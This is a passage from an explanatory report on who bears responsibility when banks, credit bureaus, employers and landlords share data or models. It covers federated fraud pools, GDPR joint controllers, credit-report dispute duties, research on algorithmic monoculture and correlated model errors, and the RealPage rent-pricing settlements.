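Google Cloud, a partner in Swift's federated trials, describes a design that leaves the fraud labels with each bank and uses secure aggregation. This protects customers' privacy, but it means nobody could compare the banks' labels the way FICO can. The trials also used artificial payments, so the doubled detection rate shows little about how the model would perform when banks define fraud differently. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions, which would be a much better test.

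The Dutch experience shows that the law can stop banks from pooling transaction data. In 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to search their combined payments for signs of money laundering. TMNL used business customers' transactions, with the customers' identities disguised. A bill would have given joint monitoring a firmer legal basis, but the Dutch data protection authority warned in 2022 that it would allow mass surveillance by banks.

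The banks decided in 2024 to cut TMNL back because of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027. The regulation allows banks to exchange information in partnerships, but mainly about higher-risk customers, whereas TMNL screened everybody's payments. A bank in such a partnership must also assess the information it receives before it acts against a customer. Restricting what banks share makes laundering harder to detect, since a launderer who spreads payments over five banks may look ordinary at each of them. But it also limits how many innocent people one bank's error can affect.

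### The supervisors' rule

When a bank uses a model it bought, supervisors treat that as the bank's own decision. This affects even banks that build their own systems. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026), 93% of financial institutions that develop fraud systems in-house also use vendors' technology.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own. Banks were to ask what data the vendor had used and whether it was representative of the bank's business, and to keep checking results against the bank's experience. Under joint guidance on third parties issued in 2023, hiring a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility for what the supplier does on its behalf.

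The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes this binding for digital services. A bank that buys such a service remains fully responsible for complying with financial law. If the service supports an important function, the contract must give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks should make sure that a vendor's model meets their own validation standards and that the vendor's data are relevant to them.

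All of this is hard when the data belong to competitors. An audit of the vendor would show how it handles records, but probably not whether Bank E's labels are correct. If the pool uses federated learning, the vendor does not have the records either.

The American guidance of 2011 covers part of the problem. According to the guidance, a bank that cannot see inside a vendor's model may have to rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, and on comparison with other models. Bank B could take a past payment to a domestic supplier, change only the destination to a foreign country, and see how far the score rises. It could also run its own past transfers through the model before using it. In one of the earlier examples, Bank B has 50 good transfers abroad by small firms. If the model would block all of them, the bank would almost certainly notice the fault in this test.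 If the model would block only 2% of such transfers, there is a 36% chance that all 50 would pass.

So a small bank can reasonably be expected to notice a large error affecting its customers, but not a small one. It also gets little feedback once the model is in use, because it rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. Investigating a random sample of blocked payments would help, as would letting an independent auditor check all five banks' labels. A supervisor is well placed to insist on the audit, since no bank wants to be the first to open its files.

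### Joint controllers

EU data protection law can give a wrongly flagged person a claim against banks they have no contract with. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and parties that decide this together are joint controllers. Five banks are probably joint controllers if they agree to train a common fraud model on their customers' payments and choose together which data to use.

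Members of a federated pool can be jointly responsible for training on records they have never seen, even though each keeps its own data. This follows from a 2018 case about a German company's Facebook page, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a party can be a joint controller without having access to the personal data. Scrambling names and account numbers may not remove that responsibility if someone could still realistically identify the people.

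Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person may exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the controllers have agreed among themselves. If several controllers are responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing, each is liable for all of it, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them. A controller is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

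However, the GDPR protects people, not companies, so the importer has a claim only as a sole trader. A wrong score is not automatically a breach, so the trader would need to show one, perhaps that the banks took no reasonable steps to keep their labels accurate. In a 2019 case about a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, the Court also held that joint responsibility covers only the stages the parties decide together. The five banks may therefore share responsibility for the training, but Bank B alone decided to freeze the account.

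The right to correct one's data is of little use to the importer, because every record about them may be accurate. The false labels are on the records of Bank E's customers. In a dispute over a credit record, by contrast, the customer can usually point to a false entry about themselves. The right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person is more useful. Even where the law allows such a decision, the importer can generally ask for a human to review it.

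### Protection for banks that share in good faith

Banks that share suspicions risk lawsuits from the customers they name, so several countries protect them by statute. Singapore did this for COSMIC, a platform that the Monetary Authority launched in April 2024 with six large banks. The banks use it to exchange information about customers who show several warning signs of financial crime. The law protects a bank from civil liability for sharing information if it acts with reasonable care and in good faith. Banks are expected to give customers a chance to explain before ending the relationship.

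The United States similarly protects institutions that share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing. A 2023 British law protects banks from certain claims for breach of confidence but leaves data protection law in place.

These laws concern information about particular suspects, and they may not cover millions of labels sent to train a model. If a country extended such protection to training data, Bank E would be safe if its labels had passed sensible checks, but not if it had ignored a warning from its own staff. That seems fair, because banks would contribute less if they feared a lawsuit over every honest mistake. However, the protection covers only sharing, so Bank B would still be responsible for the freeze and might find it harder to recover the cost from Bank E.

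### From the frozen account to a remedy

The importer, a sole trader in an EU country, orders a €20,000 payment on a Monday, and Bank B freezes the account. The supplier charges €100 in late-payment interest and cancels a discount worth €2,900. Trying another of the five banks may not help, since they all use the same model.

Complaining to Bank B is the quickest remedy. EU payment law normally requires a bank to tell the customer that it has refused a payment, give the reason if possible, and explain how to correct a factual mistake. But if Bank B suspects money laundering, it may be forbidden to explain. In this case, an employee reads the supplier's invoice and releases the money after nine days.

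The €3,000 is harder to recover. Under the EU rules, a bank that executes a payment late owes the resulting charges and interest, which here means €100. Whether it owes the rest depends on national contract law. But if the account's terms allowed Bank B to refuse the payment, the payment doesn't count as late.

Such terms helped protect HSBC in the English case Shah v HSBC. Jayesh Shah and his wife claimed more than $300 million after the bank delayed four transfers. They lost in 2012 because the court accepted that HSBC's staff had genuinely suspected money laundering and that the contract implicitly allowed the bank to wait. Bank B would have a weaker defence if it had relied on the score alone, without any of its staff suspecting anything.

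If Bank B does pay, it can first try to recover the money from the vendor. Contracts for business software commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at a year's fees, and seldom guarantee that every score will be right. The vendor could also reply that Bank B chose the threshold. In an arrangement like Falcon, each bank signs with the vendor and not with the other banks, so Bank B may have no contract under which to sue Bank E. A jointly owned pool could include a right to sue other members in its membership agreement. Otherwise, Bank B could use the GDPR's right of recourse if it compensated the trader for a breach that both banks had committed.

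The table shows how the €3,000 might be split, leaving out legal costs and assuming that the vendor pays nothing. The last row applies if a court sets Bank E's share at 60%.

| Outcome | Importer bears | Bank B bears | Bank E bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account's terms allowed the freeze | €3,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Bank B owes only charges and interest | €2,900 | €100 | €0 |
| Bank B owes everything but cannot prove Bank E's part | €0 | €3,000 | €0 |
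| Bank B owes everything and proves Bank E's part | €0 | €1,200 | €1,800 |

The last outcome is unlikely for a single customer, because retraining a model and hiring experts would cost far more than €1,800. If the same labels had frozen 400 accounts with similar losses, €1.2 million would be at stake and an investigation might be worth it. Bank E is therefore more likely to pay for a large error than for a small one, even if it was equally careless in both.

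Compensating the importer does not fix the model. Bank B can protect its own customers the same day by adding an exception for small firms' transfers abroad, though this may let some real fraud through. The other banks will keep freezing accounts until they add the same exception, or until Bank E corrects its labels and the vendor retrains the model.

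## How do credit bureaus divide responsibility for errors?

American law on credit reports gives each party a separate duty instead of dividing one loss among them. The bureau must follow careful procedures, the lender that supplied a record must investigate disputes about it, and the lender that relied on the record must tell the customer why it refused them credit. These duties work reasonably well for false entries that customers can see, but they do much less about faults in the model that turns the entries into a score.

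### A shared record and a shared score

Credit bureaus are the oldest large example of rivals contributing to one shared record. Equifax began in Atlanta in 1899 as the Retail Credit Company, which collected shopkeepers' reports on whether customers paid their debts. Today Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each keep files on most American adults. Lenders compete for the same borrowers, but they send the bureaus regular updates on balances and late payments because each wants to know what its applicants owe elsewhere. Firms that supply these records are called furnishers, and most also buy credit reports.

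Lenders usually buy a score rather than read a person's file line by line. A model calculates the score from the file to predict whether the person will repay. FICO's scores dominate this market. In 2006 the three bureaus, which compete for lenders' business, launched a rival score through their jointly owned company, VantageScore. VantageScore develops its model on records from all three, and each bureau then applies the model to its own files. A person's VantageScore can therefore differ between bureaus on the same day, for example because a lender reported a default to only one of them.

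When Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, it was concerned with the credit records that lenders share, not the model that the bureaus now have in common.

### Who must do what

The Act requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", which is a duty of care rather than a guarantee of accuracy. Foley's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely* describes a June 2026 ruling about a man whose report included his twin brother's speeding ticket. An official court website had treated the twins as one person, and the appeal court held that the bureau had not broken the Act by relying on the website.

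Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a furnisher, such as a lender, must not report information that it knows or has good reason to believe is wrong, and it must promptly correct mistakes it discovers. But only regulators can enforce these rules. A consumer can sue a furnisher under the Act only for failing to properly investigate a dispute made through a bureau. A complaint made directly to the furnisher isn't enough.

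| Party | Main duties | When the customer can sue under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau | Use reasonable procedures for accuracy; reinvestigate disputed entries | When careless procedures produce a wrong report, or when it handles a dispute badly |
| Furnisher | Report accurately; investigate disputes that a bureau passes on | Only over the investigation |
| Lender that uses the report | Tell the customer when the report led to a refusal | Hardly ever, because most courts leave this duty to regulators |

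The usual argument for protecting furnishers is that American lenders report voluntarily and might stop if every wrong entry could lead to a lawsuit. But this protection means that a careless lender usually pays nothing for its first mistake about a customer. Regulators can step in. Mithal, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the debt buyer Asset Acceptance had agreed to a $2.5 million judgment after the FTC accused it of knowingly reporting inaccurate debts, among other things. A bureau that pays a customer is unlikely to recover the money from the furnisher under the Act, because federal courts have mostly found that the Act gives it no right to do so.

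### One false default

Suppose Bank E reports to Equifax that a customer defaulted on a $4,000 loan that she had repaid. She applies to Bank B for a car loan, and Bank B refuses because of the default in her Equifax file. Bank B must tell her that the report contributed to the refusal, name Equifax, and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. If it used a score, it must disclose that too. Bank B doesn't have to find out whether the default was real.

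She disputes the entry and attaches a letter confirming her last payment. Equifax has five business days to send the dispute and all the relevant information to Bank E, and 30 days to finish investigating, or 45 if she sends more evidence during those 30 days. The dispute goes through e-OSCAR, a system Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus. The system converts her complaint into one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a little text, and attaches her letter. Bank E replies with a two-digit code to report whether the entry is accurate or needs to be changed or deleted.

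If Bank E admits the mistake, Equifax removes the default, and Bank E must also correct it at the other national bureaus it reported to. The default no longer affects the customer's next score.

If Bank E confirms the default without checking properly, she can sue both Bank E and Equifax. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a similar case in Illinois. A woman's report showed a growing debt even though her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest. She sued the issuer and three bureaus, and in January the court refused the bureaus' request to dismiss the case.

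A deleted default can reappear if Bank E sells the supposed debt to a collector, which then reports it again. A bureau may not reinsert a deleted entry unless the furnisher certifies that it is accurate, and the bureau must tell the customer within five business days of reinserting it. But Equifax's system recognised an old entry only if certain fields matched almost exactly, so the same debt reported by a new furnisher could return to the file without these checks.

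The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, closed an investigation of Equifax with a *Consent Order* (2025). The *Consent Order* found that Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month. In the vast majority, Equifax accepted without any review the answer it got from the furnisher (the company that supplied the data), even when the customer's documents contradicted that answer. It also had no way to take a furnisher's frequent errors into account when it judged a dispute. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

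Credit bureaus therefore rely largely on the firm that made the mistake to identify it. This costs little, and it works when the furnisher is honest and makes some effort. But a bank that has lost its repayment records, or doesn't want to pay staff to look for them, can confirm the entry without checking it.

### How often reports are wrong

The FTC's 2012 accuracy study is still the best evidence on how often credit reports are wrong. Its research team asked 1,001 randomly selected consumers to review their 2,968 credit reports with a trained helper. The team encouraged anyone who found a potentially important error to dispute it, then obtained the reports again and compared the new scores with the old ones.

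Of the 1,001 participants, 262 disputed something and 206 got at least one report changed. The changes affected the scores of 129 people, or 13% of participants. One participant in 20 moved into a better risk category, which would probably have made their borrowing cheaper. According to the FTC, about one participant in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, but only one in 250 had a change of more than 100.

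The study treated every changed report as proof of an error. This could overstate the problem, because a bureau must delete an entry that the furnisher fails to verify in time, even if the entry is true. The study could also have missed some errors, because a furnisher may confirm a false entry. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC spoke to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 still believed their reports were wrong.

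A 2011 industry-funded study by the Policy and Economic Research Council sounds much more reassuring. It found that fewer than 1% of reports contained an error whose correction raised the score by 25 points or more. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this study counted reports rather than people, and its participants, who had no trained helper, probably missed more errors.

Monthly complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million for all of 2025, of which 5.1 million concerned the three big bureaus. The number of people who complained is lower, because one person can complain about four companies at once. Companies closed 40% of the complaints with a correction or other non-monetary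 help, and 51% with only an explanation.

According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, the CFPB blames much of the rise in complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that dispute accurate entries. The National Consumer Law Center replies that the complaints reflect real errors. Both are probably right to some extent. The number of complaints doesn't show how many involve real errors, so the rise doesn't establish that reports have become several times less accurate.

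The bureaus' own answers don't help much either. About 90% of the people who complained said they had already disputed the problem with the bureau. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), Experian confirmed these earlier disputes about that often, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% of them and TransUnion about 30%. The three companies hold files on much the same people, so the gap suggests they keep or count their records differently. The CFPB also asks each bureau whether its first investigation found a furnisher's error, but only Equifax had recorded any, and the industry still can't say what share of its errors comes from lenders.

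This matters more when regulators are less active, because customers can't enforce the furnisher's duty of accuracy themselves. According to Goodwin, the CFPB dropped six credit reporting cases in 2025 and largely stopped bringing new ones. Goodwin expected any further cases to concern furnishers.

### Right records, wrong scores

In 2022 Equifax sold wrong scores for three weeks even though the underlying records were largely right. On 17 March it changed the code on a server that calculates scores and, according to the CFPB, put test code into live use. Some calculations then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date had been two years in the past, for example, a late payment from 25 months ago would have looked one month old.

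Scoring models such as FICO's then worked correctly on these wrong inputs. Equifax calculated that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of them had lost 25 points or more. It fixed the code on 8 April but did not publicly acknowledge the wrong scores until August (AJC, 2026).

None of these people could have found the fault by checking their reports for false entries, and they couldn't have compared the wrong score with the right one because only Equifax could calculate both. But it was easy to establish that Equifax alone was responsible, without estimating anyone's share. The furnishers had reported properly, FICO's formula was sound, and Equifax could run the correct code on the same files to find out how much each person's score had changed.

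The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million in January 2025 for this fault and its handling of disputes. The fine did not go to the people affected (WTOP, 2025). A federal court provisionally approved a separate $100 million settlement for them on 17 August 2026. It covers about four million people whose scores or related data went to third parties, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the court will hold its final hearing on 22 January 2027, Kiplinger reports.

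The fund comes to $25 per person before legal costs, but only people who submit a claim will share it. Most of the four million people probably lost nothing. Someone who paid 8% instead of 7% on a five-year, $25,000 car loan would have lost about $710.

The settlement covers only scores that reached third parties, which is consistent with an earlier Supreme Court decision, TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages for the false flags. A person therefore has little basis to sue in federal court over a wrong record that has not been sent to anyone, however careless the bureau was.

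### Lenders that misreport to keep customers

Lenders also have a reason to misreport on purpose, because an accurate record shows rivals which customers are worth poaching. Such misreporting is a milder version of the sabotage that Dorner and colleagues modelled.

The clearest evidence comes from Argentina, where the central bank runs a registry of borrowers and their credit ratings. In 2017, Mariassunta Giannetti, José Liberti and Jason Sturgess published a study of what banks did when they had to disclose previously private ratings to rivals. The timing of the disclosure let the researchers distinguish rating changes based on new information about a borrower from changes meant to mislead competitors. Before the ratings became visible, banks downgraded good borrowers about whom they had favourable private information, which made those customers less attractive to rivals. They also upgraded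 weak borrowers who owed money to several banks, apparently to stop the other banks from rushing to call in their loans.

The errors therefore ran in both directions, and the registry was less useful for directing credit to good borrowers than it would have been with honest ratings. Dishonest ratings are also hard to police. An auditor can compare a reported payment with the bank's accounts, but a rating, like many fraud labels, is a judgement, and a bank can defend a slightly pessimistic one.

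American lenders could get a similar result by leaving information out. For years Capital One, a large card issuer, did not report its customers' credit limits. Scoring models factor in how much of their limit people use, and when the limit was missing they often used the highest past balance instead. A customer with a limit of $10,000, a balance of $2,000 and a highest past balance of $2,500 would be using 20% of her limit but would appear to rival lenders to be using 80%. Her score would fall and she would get fewer competing offers, even though every figure Capital One reported about her was true.

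In 1999 the Comptroller of the Currency, John Hawke, warned that some lenders were withholding information about riskier borrowers so that competitors couldn't lure away the best of them. The bureaus responded by threatening to cut off lenders that did not report in full. Federal Reserve economists found that about 70% of people in a 1999 sample had at least one card or similar account without a reported limit, compared with 46% in 2003. The threat probably helped, but Capital One withheld limits until 2007. A bureau that expels a very large lender loses that lender's data and fees. Under federal guidelines in force since 2010, furnishers should include the credit limit.

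Under a formal rule of reciprocity, British lenders receive only the level of data that they contribute. This discourages them from using other lenders' records without sharing their own, but it can't by itself stop them from contributing records that are subtly wrong. PayNet, an American bureau for business loans, goes further by admitting only lenders that agree to share all their past and future loan files. It collects these files directly from the lenders' computer systems, which leaves lenders less room to hide good customers.

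Liberti, Sturgess and Andrew Sutherland later studied how PayNet grew. Lenders weighed access to new markets against more competition for their own borrowers. Those that stayed out at first lost customers to members until they joined too. Antonio Doblas-Madrid and Raoul Minetti found that late payments and defaults fell after lenders joined. So full sharing can be worthwhile for rivals, provided that the bureau has enough members that lenders lose customers by staying out, and that it can see the original files, which federated learning prevents.

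### Correcting a record and correcting a model

A wrong record can affect a credit score through the person's file or, if the model was trained on that record, through the model's weights. A successful dispute corrects the file, which makes the next score right, but doesn't change the weights.

This hardly matters for a single false default, because one record among millions barely affects the weights. It matters when one furnisher makes the same mistake many times. Suppose the training data include 10,000 borrowers with two store cards, of whom 300 really defaulted, and one lender falsely reports another 200 as defaults. The model learns a default rate of 5% instead of 3%. All 200 people dispute the entries and win, which corrects their files, but the model will keep predicting 5% for anyone with two store cards until someone retrains it. A bank that refuses applicants above 4% will turn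 away a woman with two store cards who, like the importer, has no false entry in her own file to dispute.

It is also unclear whether the duty of accuracy would help her. The CFPB applied it to Equifax's wrong scores, but those were wrong because the scoring models had received the wrong inputs. In the store card example, the bureau could reply that it had calculated the score as designed, and that a prediction isn't a statement of fact about her.

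Parts of the system would still suit a pool that trains a model. The customer complains to one body, which must pass the complaint to the source by a deadline, and a member that admits an error must correct it everywhere it sent the record. For a trained model, the equivalent of the 30-day limit would be a deadline for retraining after a member confirms a large error. Copies of the old model would also have to be deleted. Equifax had a small version of this problem in 2022, when another coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. It fixed the code in April but was still removing the duplicates in November.

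The most useful idea to borrow may be the 2025 order's requirement that Equifax keep figures on each furnisher. Equifax had to track how often a furnisher gave illogical answers, how often its customers had to dispute the same entry again, and how often it insisted its records were right. Equifax also had to identify furnishers that failed so often that it should remove their data. FICO, which can already compare its banks' fraud labels, could keep similar figures on how each bank answers disputes. It could then identify a bank that was often wrong without anyone having to trace a particular refusal to that bank.

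### Is a hiring model a credit bureau?

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI may decide whether these duties already apply to some AI models. Eightfold's software scores job applicants for large employers, on a scale of 0 to 5 according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). In January 2026 two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and two state laws, according to Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. The Act covers reports for hiring as well as for credit. The applicants argue that the scores are consumer reports, which would make Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, the Act's term for a bureau. If they are right, applicants should have been told about the reports and given a way to dispute them.

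The Act's definition includes any firm that, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers to supply reports to third parties. Whether Eightfold fits depends partly on where its information comes from. The applicants say that it gathers data from several sources, including social media profiles, much as a bureau does. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it only makes software, which employers use internally to analyse what applicants have given them, which would mean it is not a bureau.

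Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case has moved to a federal court in the district that includes San Francisco. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the question as undecided in October. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question, because the consumer reporting laws are decades old and the suit would stretch developers' responsibility too far.

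The age of the law is a weak objection, since an applicant who loses a job over a false statement is in much the same position as a borrower who loses a loan. A shared model that falls between the two descriptions is a harder problem. A vendor might score each applicant using only what that applicant sent to the employer, but with a model trained on rival employers' past decisions. The vendor looks like a software maker because no file about the applicant passes between the rivals. But it still evaluates people for a fee, and one employer's bad records can lead another to reject the applicant.

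## Who is responsible when the harm comes from everyone using the same model?

Some harms come from the sharing itself and can occur even if every institution's records are correct. If one lender wrongly refuses an applicant, she can try another, but this won't help if they all use the same model. Landlords who take their prices from the same software may stop undercutting one another. An auditor who looks at one company at a time can easily miss such harms, and each company can truthfully say that it only did what its rivals did.

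### Five lenders and one applicant

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given applicant in this group is 0.1⁵, so about 10 in every million would be unable to borrow from any of the five. If the lenders share one model, they all refuse the same people, and the number rises to 100,000 in every million.

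An auditor examining any one lender would find an error rate of 10% in both cases. To notice the difference, the auditor would have to follow the same applicants from lender to lender.

The total number of wrongful refusals is also the same, but independent lenders spread them over more people. About 41% of sound applicants would get at least one, compared with 10% under the shared model. Most of them would only have to fill in another form, which is much less serious than having nowhere left to apply.

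Real lenders usually fall in between. If half of each lender's wrongful refusals came from something they all share, such as a credit score trained on contaminated records, and the rest were independent, about one creditworthy applicant in 20 would be refused by every lender.

### How often different systems fail the same people

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens with commercial AI services. They compared three competing services on each of 11 datasets, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In every dataset, all three services failed on the same input more often than independent errors would explain. The table gives three examples.

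| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if errors were independent | All three wrong, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging whether reviews are positive (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

These services came from different companies, so buying from different vendors does not guarantee independent errors. Part of the overlap may arise because some inputs are harder than others, although the researchers easily labelled the examples they looked at. Human judgement does not guarantee independent errors either, since dermatologists' results on images of skin conditions overlapped even more than the models' did. However, the models' results overlapped more on darker skin, while the dermatologists'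 did not.

Bommasani and colleagues had earlier tested, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), whether models that share training data or a base model fail more of the same people. Models trained on the same data reliably did. Results were mixed for models built on the same base model, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it.

Language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Lenders that each bought the best model available could therefore end up with similar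 errors without intending to. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases in language models can also make some groups of job applicants more likely than others to be rejected everywhere.

### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

Sharing an algorithm can hurt the firms too, even if it is more accurate than what they used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a vendor's algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second has to take the second-ranked candidate.

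In one standard model of imperfect rankings, the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking π is

$$\Pr[\pi] \propto \varphi^{-d}$$

where d is the number of pairs of candidates that π puts in the wrong order, and a higher φ means greater accuracy. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. With φ = 2, a firm's staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time. With φ = 2.17, the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

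| Rankings used | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own staff | 62.1 each |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 for that firm, 61.5 for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 61.8 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Both then end up slightly worse off than if neither had used it. The algorithm improves the first hire, but the second firm no longer gets an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

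Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for some level of accuracy whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates behind. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, an independent ranking is worth no more than a shared one, so sharing does no harm. In some cases with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

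The losses in their examples are small. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In the example above, the loss disappears when the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That is reassuring for employers, but the same people can still be rejected for every job in a market that does well overall.

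### The case for sharing

The best argument for a shared model is that it may make fewer mistakes. If pooling data cut the five lenders' error rate from 10% to 5%, wrongful refusals would fall by half. That would clearly help people who apply to only one lender. But all five lenders would refuse the same one in 20 sound applicants, 5,000 times as many as would be refused by all five if each lender had a 10% error rate and their errors were independent. No realistic gain in accuracy would close that gap, so the case for sharing is strongest where people get only one decision.

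Applicants can benefit in other ways when employers share an algorithm. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) finds that more of them get their first choice of employer, and that the number of applications each person can send matters less.

A shared model is also easier to repair, because one correction reaches everyone who uses it. When institutions use separate models, improvements often miss the people who most need them. Toups and colleagues found that when one of the commercial services improved, only 10% of the gains were on inputs that both of its rivals had got wrong, although such inputs made up 27% of the possible gains. In one case, Amazon's service corrected 303 mistakes in a year, none of them on an input that both rivals had got wrong. But somebody has to notice a shared model's fault before it can be corrected, and an applicant whom every lender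 refuses has no acceptance to point to as evidence.

### The RealPage cases

A shared model can also do harm by working as intended. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on one of these landlords, Willow Bridge, describes how competing landlords sent RealPage private lease details every day, including renewals and rents. RealPage's software used these details to recommend rents to their rivals. The department argues that landlords who can't see one another's private data are more likely to compete on price.

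The U.S. Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the suit in January 2025. They accused the landlords of unlawfully agreeing with RealPage to share private data and align their prices. Under this theory, rivals can break antitrust law through a shared vendor without contacting one another. However, the government also alleged that some landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's meetings.

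The complaint also covered the software's design, which allegedly prevented it from recommending rents below a floor based on competitors' data but let it exceed the matching ceiling. If the best rent for a flat is equally likely to be $1,900 or $2,100, a floor of $1,950 raises the average recommendation from $2,000 to $2,025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement RealPage agreed to in November 2025. The company has to follow the terms while the court considers them. The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina covers Greystar, a landlord that, according to Courthouse News, manages more than 820,000 homes.

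| | RealPage | Greystar |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending rents | May not use other landlords' private data, with narrow exceptions | May not use software that does |
| Training models | May use private data only if they are at least 12 months old and not from an active lease | May not use models trained on other owners' private data |
| Limits on price changes | Must let rents fall below the floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling | May not use a floor based on other owners' private data |
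| Checks | An outside monitor for three years, which the government can extend | An antitrust compliance officer and, for most other vendors' software, a certificate from the vendor |

The judgment lets Greystar use any product that meets RealPage's terms, so Greystar's rents may still depend on a model trained on rivals' old leases, even though its own training rule looks stricter than RealPage's. The government reasons that such a model can learn how renters generally behave without revealing that a competitor has empty flats this week. To prevent local coordination, RealPage's terms also bar it from training its current models to distinguish areas smaller than a state.

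Willow Bridge agreed in July 2026 not to pool private data from different owners in its own pricing software, even if the owners are all its clients. Otherwise, a large manager could use its own software to coordinate its clients' rents without RealPage.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the federal government no penalty. One of its lawyers told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation had prompted the first lawsuits, that RealPage's use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Renters sued separately. The companies that settled with them deny wrongdoing, and the settlements total $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A court approved the settlements in October 2026, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

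The companies had a strong reason to settle. Under federal antitrust law, victims can recover three times their loss, and any company that took part can be held liable for the full amount. The Supreme Court ruled in Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981) that a company that pays has no right to make the others share the cost. If tenants had proved an overcharge of $100 million, a landlord responsible for a tenth of it could have owed $300 million, minus what others had already paid in settlements.

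A July ruling allows four states and the District of Columbia to keep seeking fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents, because the renters' settlements cover that, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In September, other states argued that RealPage's federal deal does not end their own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

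### State laws on common pricing algorithms

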